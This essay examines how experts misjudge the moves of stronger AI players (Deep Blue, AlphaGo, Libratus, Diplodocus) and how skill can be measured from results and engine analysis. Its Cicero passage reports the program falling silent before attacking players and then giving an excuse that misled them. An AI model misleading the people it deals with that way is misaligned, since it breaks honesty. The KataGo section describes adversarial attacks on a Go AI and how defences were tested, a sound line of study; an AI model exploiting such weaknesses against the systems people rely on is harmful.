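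Neither Campbell's nor Kasparov's account settles whether the bug in the first game caused Kasparov to resign the second. Campbell thinks Kasparov may have overlooked the draw because he assumed the machine would never allow one, but told Foo that he did not know whether this was true. Kasparov responded through his long-time aide Mig Greengard, who reported that Kasparov called the idea ridiculous and said the rook move had no effect on him. Campbell was guessing at an opponent's thoughts, and people are bad at explaining why they failed to notice something.

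Evidence from 1997 supports part of Nate Silver's story. Nunn's notes from that year refer readers to an article by "Frederic" about the check that Deep Blue did not give. "Frederic" is presumably Frederic Friedel, a member of Kasparov's team, so someone close to Kasparov did study the position. That does not show what Kasparov concluded from it. In a 2014 piece about the documentary version of the story, Friedel told readers to judge for themselves whether Kasparov had really thought the move was good.

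Greengard instead traces the shock to the second game, when Deep Blue ignored the bait and played a much better move. Kasparov no longer knew whether his opponent made ordinary computer mistakes, or any mistakes, so he gave it the benefit of the doubt. It did not occur to him that a player could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game". In this account Kasparov still overestimates the machine, but because of a good move he had just seen rather than a bug from the day before. This is more plausible than the bug explanation, and it doesn't contradict Kasparov's denial.

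Kasparov may also have missed the draw, which grandmasters and computer experts needed some time and the chess programs of the day to confirm. In any case, respect for his opponent was a bad reason not to try the queen move. He was about to lose the game anyway, so he risked nothing by playing it, even if he thought Deep Blue was very unlikely to have made a mistake.

### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Territory is easiest to enclose along the edges. Players traditionally use stones on the third line from the edge to claim territory, and stones on the fourth line to build strength towards the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. It gives the opponent territory along the side in return for influence in the middle.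 Go teachers accepted that trade when the new stone stood on the third or fourth line. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was a shoulder hit on the fifth line, which seemed to give Lee too much territory.

The best-known reactions come from the English-language broadcast. Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently thinking that someone had entered the wrong coordinates. His co-commentator Chris Garlock, who edited a Go magazine and was not a professional player, said "I thought it was a mistake." People often attribute that sentence to experts in general, but the suspicion was widespread. *The Human Dethroning Continues* (Conn, 2016) reported the same day that many commentators had suspected errors in AlphaGo's surprising moves. AlphaGo's lead researcher later recalled that players wondered whether the operator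 had put the stone in the wrong place. This differs from suspecting that the program had blundered, because it assumes that AlphaGo would never have chosen such a move.

People who had worked on AlphaGo could not explain the move either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes a recollection by Marc Lanctot, who watched from DeepMind's London office. Lanctot recalls that his colleague Lucas Baker, who was explaining the match to the others, was taken aback and paused. The group spent the next hour or two discussing what AlphaGo's plan might be. In Seoul, AlphaGo's running estimate showed confidence around the middle of the game, but Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told reporters that "the team wasn't very confident".

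Fan Hui, the European champion, changed his mind more quickly. The move puzzled him at first, but after looking at how the stone worked with those already on the board, he called it beautiful and said he had never seen a human play such a move. He had lost all five games of a match against AlphaGo five months earlier and had since helped DeepMind test it, so he had more reason than most to assume that an odd move had a purpose. His work with DeepMind also made him less independent than the other experts.

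DeepMind's team afterwards found that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. AlphaGo had a network trained on human games to predict the next move, and it used these predictions to decide which moves to examine first. It then looked ahead from each candidate and estimated how often the resulting positions led to a win. For move 37, the look-ahead result was good enough to outweigh the low prediction. The figure therefore measures how unusual the move was, not AlphaGo's chance of winning, and most moves that a human would almost never play are bad.

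Analysis with stronger Go programs has since shown that move 37 was good, so the commentators who suspected an error were wrong, but it also contradicts accounts in which the move won the game. The programs give other moves about the same value, rate Lee's reply as good, and show little change in either side's chances over those few moves. One recent program, which learned by playing against itself, gives the move a probability of about 25 percent before looking ahead. In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running report on the match, the Korean professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on mistakes that Lee made much later, when he was short of time.

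### Lee's win in the fourth game

After three defeats, Lee won the fourth game with another move that hardly anyone expected. AlphaGo had a strong position and a large area in the middle of the board. With move 78 Lee wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones there, and AlphaGo answered badly. Redmond called Lee's move "really brilliant". According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, the same as for move 37. This time the low estimate hurt AlphaGo, because it searched little into replies it rated unlikely and so had hardly examined this one.

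Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo had made its mistake on move 79, when it estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent, and that the estimate fell sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo then played a series of moves that looked like beginners' errors. Observers could not immediately dismiss them, because move 37 had looked wrong three days earlier and had turned out well. A move that looks like a mistake is less likely to be one when a strong player makes it. But these moves were bad, and AlphaGo resigned after move 180.

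The same uncertainty arose in the fifth game, which AlphaGo won. Redmond said that move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in the fourth game. Google's summary on the same page says that an early move that looked like a mistake "could have been a creative and effective new move". AlphaGo's win doesn't show which view is right, since a strong player can win a 280-move game despite one bad move.

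### Winning chance and winning margin

When AlphaGo was ahead, it also puzzled commentators by playing safe moves that gave up points. DeepMind had trained it to maximise its chance of winning, not the size of its lead, and a half-point win in Go counts the same as a 50-point win.

Suppose a player expects to finish 10 points ahead, and the final margin follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The chance of winning is then 84 percent. A simplifying move loses four points on average but settles most of the fighting, which reduces the standard deviation to 4. A complicating move also loses four points on average but starts a new fight, which raises the standard deviation to 20. The table gives the chance of winning after each move, for this player and for one who expects to finish 10 points behind.

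| Expected result | Ordinary move | Simplifying move | Complicating move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points ahead | 84% | 93% | 62% |
| 10 points behind | 16% | 0.02% | 24% |

A Go player who wants only to win should simplify when ahead and complicate when behind, even if this loses four points each time. A player who wanted the largest average margin would do neither. A commentator who counts points sees the same loss in both cases and may call both moves weak, misjudging the player's skill because they have the player's aim slightly wrong. Anyone who measures skill by points lost per move will make the same error.

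This also helps to explain AlphaGo's strange play in the fourth game. When a program is losing, it may calculate that every sensible move leads to a certain but narrow defeat. It then rates a crude threat slightly higher, even if the threat works only when the opponent overlooks it and no professional would. The play looks desperate because the program's estimates take too little account of the opponent's skill.

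Some of the points that a program gives away when it is ahead make its win safer, but it loses others because its scoring doesn't reward keeping them. When it estimates a win probability near 99 percent for almost every move, the differences between the estimates are tiny and may be errors, so its choice among those moves is close to arbitrary. The estimates can also be badly wrong, as they were between moves 79 and 87.

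### Overbets, fleets and silence

Libratus, a program that beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em poker in 2017, often bet many times the amount already in the pot. Experts had learned to associate such bets with weak players. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, Noam Brown, one of the program's creators, says that people would normally bet between 25 and 100 dollars into a pot of 100, or perhaps 150 if they felt adventurous. Libratus would sometimes bet around 10,000. Brown says top players had long ignored this strategy because many bad players also bet everything for no reason.

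The value of such a bet depends on how often the player makes it as a bluff. If a player bets $100 into a $100 pot, the opponent risks $100 to win $200, so calling is profitable if the bet is a bluff more than one time in three. If the player bets $10,000 into the same pot, the opponent risks $10,000 to win $10,100, so calling is profitable only if the bet is a bluff at least about half the time. The player can therefore bluff almost as often as they hold the best hand, and an opponent with the second-best hand still gains nothing by calling. According to Brown, professionals in that position spent five minutes trying to decide.

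A single huge bet from Libratus looks exactly like one from a reckless beginner. The difference is in how each balances strong hands and bluffs, which becomes visible only over many hands. The professionals had better evidence of this than poker players normally get, because Brown's team gave them a list each evening of every hand the program had held that day. They still lost, and many high-stakes players later began to overbet too. However, Brown is describing general opinion and does not quote any professional's first reaction to one of these bets.

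In the board game Diplomacy, players form alliances and command the armies and fleets of European powers. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, a program for a version without talking. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked with Meta on a related program, told Dharna and colleagues that Diplodocus played Germany with fleets instead of the usual armies, which left Germany open to attack by France. He calls the approach extremely unintuitive but says it worked very well, because most French players did not see a Germany with fleets as a threat and left it alone. The strategy depended partly on opponents underestimating it, so it might work less well against players who had learned to punish it.

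Zijlstra now copies some of the program's ideas but still won't play its full German opening. He suspects that it would raise his average result, but he doesn't want to risk losing a game in which he might otherwise do well. He says experienced players learn to wait and see who is friendly, which gives steadier results. A program trained to maximise its average result is not trained for steadiness, so its strategy can look reckless to an expert who understands it fully but also values steady results.

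Players misread Meta's other program, Cicero, in a different way. Cicero played the full game, with conversation, and often stopped replying to a player it was about to harm, then later apologised for not having seen the message in time. Many players took this for an honest mistake and kept cooperating, though the excuse worked less well when Cicero repeated it to the same person.

Zijlstra explains that Cicero wrote only messages that matched its plans, and a filter then discarded any that would hurt its position. When Cicero planned to attack someone, the filter discarded every candidate, so it sent nothing. The apology was probably a phrase that people in the training data used after a silence. The players who took the silence for carelessness were wrong, but an observer who took the whole sequence for a carefully planned deception would be crediting Cicero with a plan when the filter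 and imitation are enough to explain what it did.

### What commentary can show

A commentator's first reaction on a live broadcast is unusually good evidence of how an expert judges a move they do not understand, because the commentator does not yet know the result. Redmond's reaction, for example, is on video, which shows him moving the stone. Memories are less reliable, and much of what people now repeat about Deep Blue's rook move comes from interviews given 15 years later. No published remark from that evening shows Kasparov calling the move deep.

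Commentators also have to keep talking, so a remark such as "I thought it was a mistake" may be a passing impression rather than a considered verdict. They hear each other, so their verdicts are not independent. The choices experts later make at their own risk are often more informative than their commentary. Poker professionals who adopt overbets, for example, are risking their own money on a strategy they used to dismiss. Many ordinary Go players have changed their openings because they heard that the old ones were bad, without being able to say why, so their new habits are weaker evidence.

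Famous moves are also a selected sample, like famous intelligence failures. Move 37 appeared on T-shirts, but the computer moves that commentators rightly called mistakes did not, and *AI Finds A Way* deliberately collects surprises.

The Deep Blue team came closer to a fair sample while preparing the machine. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell describes how the grandmaster Joel Benjamin played against it every day and sent the engineers notes about any move that looked suspicious, including moves it had only considered. They investigated his complaints whether or not the move was memorable, and found that some came from faults in the program and others from Benjamin's own mistakes. Campbell recalls many cases where the team was upset about a move and assumed it was a bug, then discovered that every alternative lost or was much worse.

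He gives no counts from which to calculate an error rate, but he says that as the programs became stronger and the engineers removed their bugs, a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug". He thinks this is because human players automatically rule out moves that seem to make no sense. This nearly always works, but it occasionally rules out a good move, which a program that examines everything will find.

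## Measuring playing strength without following the play

Commentators could disagree for years about what a move meant, but nobody disputed who had won. With enough results, an evaluator can estimate players' strength without understanding any of their moves.

### Ratings from results

Most of the chess world adopted the rating system of the Hungarian Arpad Elo in the 1970s, according to CNRS News' *How should chess players be rated*. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts their results. If players A and B have ratings Ra and Rb, then A's expected score in a game is

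E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so A should score about nine points in ten games. After each game, A's rating changes by K(S − E), where S is A's actual score and K is a constant that the federation chooses. With K at 20, A gains 1.8 points for beating B and loses 18.2 for losing. Players whose ratings are too high score less than the formula predicts, and their ratings fall.

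The formula uses only results. A win by a deep sacrifice counts the same as a win by timeout, and a spectator who thought every winning move was a mistake would still calculate the same rating. But a single result gives little information. If two equally strong players draw half their games, each has a 39 percent chance of scoring at least 3½ out of 6, as Deep Blue did against Kasparov. In Go, which usually has no draws, a player as strong as Lee Sedol would have a 19 percent chance of beating him in at least four games out of five, as AlphaGo did. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating gap of about 58 points, and it takes roughly 70 games to distinguish a gap of that size from luck.

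Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, add that ratings can drift as the pool of players changes, because the formula fixes only the differences between ratings. This makes players from different eras hard to compare. On one historical scale, Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world champion, was rated as high in 1876 as recent champions. Guid and Bratko, in *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, point out that the general quality of play was far lower then. Steinitz's rating shows how far ahead of his contemporaries he was, but it doesn't show how well he would do today.

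### Grading the moves with an engine

Guid and Bratko, computer scientists at the University of Ljubljana, wanted to compare champions who never met, so in 2006 they measured the quality of their moves. They used the chess program Crafty, which evaluates positions in units of a pawn. Their main measure was the average loss per move:

average loss = Σ |value of Crafty's best move − value of the move played| / number of moves

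If the chess engine Crafty rates its own choice at 0.60 pawns and the player's move at 0.35, the player's loss is 0.25 pawns. Crafty searched 12 plies (single moves by one side) ahead in more than 37,000 positions from 1,397 games in world championship matches. Guid and Bratko left out the first 11 moves of each game because recent champions know far more about openings than earlier ones did. They also left out moves in positions that Crafty evaluated as won or lost, because a player who is winning easily may sensibly choose a safe move over the best one.

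José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the lowest average loss of the 14 champions, at 0.101 pawns. Vladimir Kramnik followed with 0.106, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov lost about 0.13 each, and Steinitz came last with 0.230. But Capablanca also had the simplest positions, in which champions make fewer errors. Guid and Bratko measured a position's difficulty by how much Crafty's choice of move changed as it searched deeper. They estimated that if the champions had all faced the same mix of easy and hard positions, Kramnik would have done slightly better than Capablanca.

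This adjustment does not account for differences in players' aims. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* notes that a tactician may improve the chances of winning by steering the game into difficult positions, but will have a worse average loss than a quieter player. The computer scientist Riis (2006) makes a related point in *Computer analysis of world champions*. When a position is drawn with perfect play, all moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent, but the best one against a human is the one most likely to lead that particular person into a mistake. Average loss, like points lost per move in Go, therefore underestimates players who give up a little to set the opponent a hard problem.

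### Can a weaker judge rank stronger players?

Crafty was rated about 2620, while world champions since 1972 have been rated around 2800. Riis argued that the ranking showed only which champions played most like Crafty. Crafty would get a perfect score by this measure, and much stronger programs would score lower. He compared letting Crafty choose the greatest champion to asking a tone-deaf judge to choose the greatest composer. He found that Crafty scored a crushing bishop move by Kasparov against Nigel Short as an error of more than two pawns and did not rank it among the 20 best moves. That game was not from a championship match, so it did not affect the ranking, but it shows the kind of error Crafty could make.

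Guid and Bratko answered with a simple model. Suppose a player finds the best move with probability P and the judge finds it with probability Q. Each position also has N inferior moves, and anyone who misses the best move picks one of these at random. The judge gives credit when both find the best move or both happen to pick the same inferior one, so the player's measured accuracy is

P′ = PQ + (1 − P)(1 − Q)/N

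Measured accuracy rises with true accuracy whenever Q is greater than 1/(N + 1), the accuracy of a judge who guesses. The table gives their example of three players with ten inferior moves, along with two other judges.

| Player | True accuracy | Judge finds 70%, errs independently | Judge finds 20%, errs independently | Judge finds 70%, makes the players' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 63.3% | 18.8% | 80% |
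| Second | 80% | 56.6% | 17.6% | 90% |
| Third | 70% | 49.9% | 16.4% | 100% |

The two judges who err independently both rank the players correctly, although neither is better than the third player. The worse judge needs far more evidence because the gaps measured with that judge are so small. Distinguishing the gap between the first two players from chance takes about 430 positions per player with the better judge and about 8,300 with the worse one.

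In the last column, everyone finds the best move in the easiest positions, and everyone who misses it chooses the same tempting alternative. The first player solves 20 percent of positions that the judge gets wrong and receives no credit for them, while the third player makes exactly the judge's mistakes and gets a perfect score. Testing more positions would only make the evaluator more confident in the reversed order. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, explicitly states the condition that the judge's wrong choices must be independent of the player's. Riis's examples suggest that Crafty did not fully meet this condition, because deep moves are hard for both weaker players and shallow programs.

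Changing the judge is one way to check for shared mistakes. In the last column, a judge who found 95 percent of the best moves would rank the players correctly, so the ranking should change as the judge improves. Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) repeated the analysis with Crafty searching from 2 to 12 plies ahead. Players who clearly differed kept their order even at two or three plies. Capablanca came first in 95 percent of the combinations of search depth and random sample. Guid's thesis reports that only 48 of the 91 pairs of champions differed by a statistically reliable margin, which leaves much of the original ranking uncertain.

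Stronger programs gave a similar ranking. Guid and Bratko's later summary, *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, reports that Rybka 3, one of the best programs of its time, also put Capablanca first, Kramnik second and Steinitz last. But it ranked Kasparov above Karpov, reversing Crafty's order, and rated Bobby Fischer considerably higher than Crafty had. Guid and Bratko accept that a program's style may favour some players to a limited extent. Rybka 3 also searched no deeper than ten plies in this test. Regan and Haworth estimate its rating at about 2650 to 2700 when it searches 13 plies, so at ten it was probably still weaker than the recent champions. The test makes a complete reversal of the ranking unlikely, but both programs could still have undervalued the same deep moves.

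### Checking move quality against results

Regan and Haworth compared the engine's evaluations with results. They collected games in which both players had ratings near the same round number, from 1600 to 2700, and had Rybka 3 evaluate the moves to a depth of 13 plies. They gave less weight to errors made when one side was well ahead, because players at every level lose more pawns per move in such positions. On their scale, dropping from an even position to one pawn behind counts as a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while dropping from two pawns ahead to one pawn ahead counts as a loss of only 0.41.

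| Elo rating | Average adjusted loss per move, 2006–2009 | Moves that matched the engine's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 0.056 | 56.3% |
| 2400 | 0.074 | 51.8% |
| 2000 | 0.115 | 46.1% |
| 1600 | 0.137 | 42.9% |

The average loss fell at almost every step up the rating scale, including the step to 2700, where the players were about as strong as the judge. This is better evidence than agreement between programs, because the ratings came from game results and were independent of Rybka. Players rated near 2600 lost 0.061 per move in the late 1970s and 0.064 thirty years later, so a given rating still meant about the same quality of play, which results alone could not have shown.

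These averages cover at least 5,000 moves per group and show that a judge can measure a group's strength without being right about any particular move. Engine analysis can also produce forecasts that can never be checked against results. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) describes how the researcher Jean-Marc Alliot analysed over two million positions from champions' games and calculated that Magnus Carlsen would have beaten Vasily Smyslov, champion in 1957, by 57 to 43. That corresponds to an Elo gap of about 49 points.

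### The superhuman program that loses to a bad player

A rating summarises a player's results against past opponents, and a new opponent may play quite differently. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to find an opponent that could beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could check how KataGo's network would respond in any position, and its training used about 14 percent as much computation as KataGo's.

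"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" describes an adversary that won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the Go program KataGo, at a setting estimated to be much stronger than the best humans. The adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. KataGo judges ordinary positions far better than any human, but it rated this winning strategy as almost certain to lose.

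The adversary is nevertheless a bad Go player and loses to amateurs. By the Elo formula, its 97.3 percent score against KataGo puts it about 620 points higher, so a rating based only on those games would make it by far the best player in the world. Ratings work only if players do not beat each other in a circle, but here amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs.

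People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

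*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added ring positions to its training, and the resulting versions reliably beat the original adversary. But a retrained adversary won 56 percent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched extensively. A different attack made the December 2023 version give away two stones for no reason. The researchers also trained KataGo for nine rounds against successive new adversaries. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender, then won 81 percent of games. It won only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as many positions, so the training had made KataGo harder to beat. Another adversary, trained for longer, still won 42 percent when the defender searched far more positions than that.

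The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and the new program lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained adversary. This counts against the idea that the original type of network causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training method is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions that its own style avoids. Novices, by contrast, can easily learn to defend against the ring attack.

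KataGo is superhuman in the positions that ordinary games produce, and its rating measures that strength well. The rating does not cover positions that an opponent has selected because KataGo misjudges them. An observer who first saw KataGo lose a ring of stones could, through human projection, wrongly expect it to play badly everywhere else. The comparison with people is also somewhat unfair, because nobody has trained a program against a fixed copy of a human champion. The copy of KataGo could not learn between games, so it could not watch for the trick after losing to it once, as a human would.

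### From AlphaZero's moves to human knowledge

Results and engine scores also do not show how a player finds its moves. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) surveyed recent chess research in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* and found that 63 of 84 groups of studies dealt with choosing a move and only 17 with planning. They warn against treating a strong move as proof of a plan. One program they discuss reached grandmaster level without searching ahead. In another, Leela Chess Zero, researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity. Researchers have also used this kind of evidence from inside a program to teach people.

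AlphaZero, a later Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts in its play that human players did not already have. They represented each concept as a direction in the numbers that AlphaZero's network computes for a position, and searched for directions associated with its plans. They kept a concept only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI system that had not already learned it could do so. They then picked chess positions to illustrate each remaining concept.

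In one such position, most players would continue their attack on the king's side by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board, and this is the only plan that keeps its advantage. Four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions like this, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then took a second test. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often on the second test. Their comments showed that they understood the plans, which often combined familiar chess ideas in ways that went against traditional principles.

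Four people are a very small sample, and practice with unusual positions may account for some of the improvement. The score counts agreement with AlphaZero, so it has the same circularity that Riis criticised in Crafty's ranking, though AlphaZero is a far stronger player. The filters selected concepts that another AI system could learn, so the result does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could acquire. But the grandmasters could find more of these moves after the lesson than before it, and could explain the plans behind them.

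## Experiments on predicting people and recognising skill

Analysts who want to avoid mirror-imaging often try to see a situation as the other side sees it. Post-mortems cannot show whether this helps, because they mostly cover failures. Experimenters can test it by asking people to predict decisions or opinions that the experimenters already know. They can also test whether people recognise an answer better than their own, as an evaluator must when a stronger agent makes an odd move.

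### Predicting how conflicts end

The forecasting researcher Kesten Green collected real disputes, disguised the names and asked people to pick the actual decision from a short list. His first study, *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), used six conflicts. A second, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), reused five of those and added three. The conflicts included a nurses' pay dispute, a takeover battle over a telephone company, and a 1975 stand-off between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates.

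Some forecasters were students using unaided judgement, and others were game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically. In a third method, simulated interaction, students acted out the dispute in the roles of the parties, and the group's decision served as the forecast. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, later tested the common advice to stand in the other person's shoes by asking people to think about how each party would view the conflict before predicting what that party would do.

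| Method | Forecasters | Conflicts | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | Students | 8 | 354 | 31% |
| Game theorists' judgement | 23 specialists | 8 | 101 | 31% |
| Role thinking | 103 students | 9 | 107 | 33% |
| Role thinking | 27 naval postgraduates | 9 | 101 | 31% |
| Simulated interaction | Groups of students | 8 | 105 | 62% |

Random guesses would have been right 28 percent of the time. With about 100 forecasts, luck alone can easily move a result by five points, so role thinking did not clearly beat guessing. Experience did not help the game theorists either. Those with less than five years of experience were right 38 percent of the time, and the others 29 percent.

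Simulated interaction beat the game theorists in all eight conflicts, which would happen about once in 256 times if the two methods were equally good. The most common outcome of the simulations was correct for seven conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was correct for three. Few people expect simulated interaction to do better. When Green asked 77 academics, managers and others to guess how accurate each method was, their median estimates were 50 percent for game theorists and 40 percent for simulated interaction.

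The hardest conflict to predict was a dispute between Dutch artists and their government over financial support. Forecasts from simulated interaction were right 29 percent of the time. Unaided students were right 5 percent of the time, below the 17 percent expected from random guessing, so most of them must have shared the same wrong idea of what the parties would do.

### Why acting out a conflict helps

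The outcome of a dispute depends on a series of offers and replies. Someone who thinks it through alone has to predict each reply and then the response to it, and the chance of an error grows with each step. If a forecaster has a 70 percent chance of getting each of three steps right, the chance of getting all three right is about 34 percent. In a simulation, another player makes the next offer, so participants can react to it instead of having to predict it.

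Playing a role also changes how people judge. Green describes an experiment in which participants read the same file on a legal dispute and estimated a fair settlement. Half knew beforehand that they would act for the complainant, and half for the defendant. Their estimates diverged because each group interpreted the file in favour of its own side. The real parties to a dispute have this bias too, so an outsider who calmly considers both sides without it may expect an agreement that neither side would accept.

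Before a change in the electricity market, executives at Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company, played the managers of competing companies in a series of trading simulations. The players' behaviour was so different from what the executives believed competitors would do that the company ignored the results. A manager later told Green that the simulations had predicted what happened, "as we were to find out to our cost". This is one manager's recollection, but it is useful because the same people predicted their competitors' behaviour more accurately by acting it out than by thinking about it.

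Simulation reproduces the parties' situation much better than their values. In *Role Playing* (2001), Green's co-author J. Scott Armstrong advises choosing players who are somewhat similar to the people they represent. Students predicted the Euphrates dispute correctly in 90 percent of simulations although none was a Syrian or Iraqi official, so similar pressures may sometimes be enough. Students seem less able to stand in for an agent that calculates in a way no person can.

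### Objections to the conflict studies

Eight conflicts is a small sample, and Green accepts that he cannot show it is representative. Critics of his first study suggested that some types of conflict might suit game theorists better, so he added three conflicts of the types that game theorists had chosen for their own forecasts. The game theorists' accuracy rose to 39 percent on these three, from 26 percent on the earlier five, but simulated interaction still reached 63 percent.

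The game theorists' measured accuracy also depends on which cases are counted. The first study had a sixth case, about a drug company's policy, which Green later excluded because it involved no interaction with another party. The game theorists averaged 37 percent over all six cases, which implies that they were right about 80 percent of the time on the excluded one. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of conflicts, but it lowers their average. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory*, argues that other features of the design favoured them. These results do not show what formal game theory can do, since there is no evidence that the game theorists built models for their forecasts.

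Green also wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts had ended. For three of the eight conflicts, most of his independent raters thought that no option fully matched what had happened. He therefore had the raters score, from 0 to 10, how useful each option would have been as a forecast. Forecasts from simulated interaction averaged 6.6, those from game theorists 4.3 and random choices 4.1, so the ranking does not depend on a strict definition of accuracy.

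Group size is a less likely explanation of role-play's advantage over unaided opinions. In the first study, about six people contributed to each role-play forecast (933 people produced 158 forecasts). But pooling opinions helps only if each is better than chance, and the unaided opinions were barely better than that.

The main weakness is that Green and Armstrong, who recommend the method, ran all of these studies. Armstrong had earlier found that role-players were right 56 percent of the time in five situations, compared with 16 percent for unaided experts. That result is only partly independent of Green's, because Green took several of his conflicts from Armstrong's research. A replication by other researchers, using conflicts whose outcome nobody yet knows, would be much more convincing.

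### Imagining another person's view and asking for it

Role thinking might work better for simpler judgements about one person than for conflicts. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) reports 25 experiments that tested this. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by reading emotions from photographs of faces or telling lies from true statements. In the next nine, they predicted what a partner or a new acquaintance would think of things such as films, jokes and works of art. One group received instructions to put themselves in the other person's shoes, and a control group did not.

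Most of the 336 people in a separate survey expected that instructing participants to take the other person's view would improve accuracy. Over all 25 experiments, the instruction reduced accuracy slightly, by 0.23 standard deviations. Participants had followed it, since they reported trying harder to take the other person's view. They were also less inclined to assume that others knew what they knew themselves, in a task that measured this tendency.

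Self-projection works well between similar people, as it did for the volunteers who learned strangers' snack preferences, so relying less on oneself does not necessarily make predictions about others more accurate. Eyal and colleagues cite a study in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences more accurately had they projected their own completely. Someone who stops projecting needs better information to replace it, and imagination supplies only what they already believe about the other person.

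The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner questions. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. Some first wrote about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking the partner about either half or all of the statements.

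| Strategy | Ratings predicted exactly, out of 20 | Number they believed they had right |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever they thought best | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining a day as the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half of the statements | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all of them | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Unsurprisingly, asking people for their opinions helps to predict those opinions. Those who asked about half of the statements did no better than the control group on the rest, partly because the researchers had chosen statements that were unrelated to each other. Everyone thought they had done far better than they had, and people who had imagined the answers were almost as confident as people who had heard them. An evaluator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the judgement rests on information or imagination.

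Correcting for mirror-imaging may still be useful despite these results. The control groups were already thinking about another person's mind, so the experiments tested only the effect of an extra instruction. Eyal and colleagues also avoided questions on which the two people were known to disagree, because there any reduction in self-projection would automatically improve accuracy. An analyst who knows that a foreign leader has different values would benefit from projecting less, but would still have to find out what those values are. Asking is less useful with an adversary, who may lie. But people also sometimes disbelieve an honest statement, as American officials did when the BJP promised nuclear weapons in its election platform.

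### Training people to project less

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, paid for trials of whether training can reduce such biases. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) gave participants a single session with either a computer game or an instructional video. Their first experiment covered three biases: believing that one is less biased than other people, looking for evidence that confirms what one already thinks, and attributing behaviour to character when circumstances explain it. The second covered social projection, which is assuming that others share one's own views and traits, along with two common errors in estimating numbers and probabilities.

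*Debiasing Decisions* found that the games reduced participants' bias scores by at least 32 percent immediately after training, and the videos by at least 19 percent. At least two months later, the reductions were still at least 24 percent for the games and 19 percent for the videos. The games included practice and personal feedback, which may explain their larger effect. Participants also improved on types of problem that the training had not covered.

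This is a large and lasting effect for one session, but the trials measured bias on test problems. As the perspective-taking experiments show, a person can project less without predicting others any better. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested the training outside the laboratory, giving 290 graduate students a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Some students were trained before the case and others after it, and they did not know the two were connected. Those trained beforehand were 29 percent less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis.

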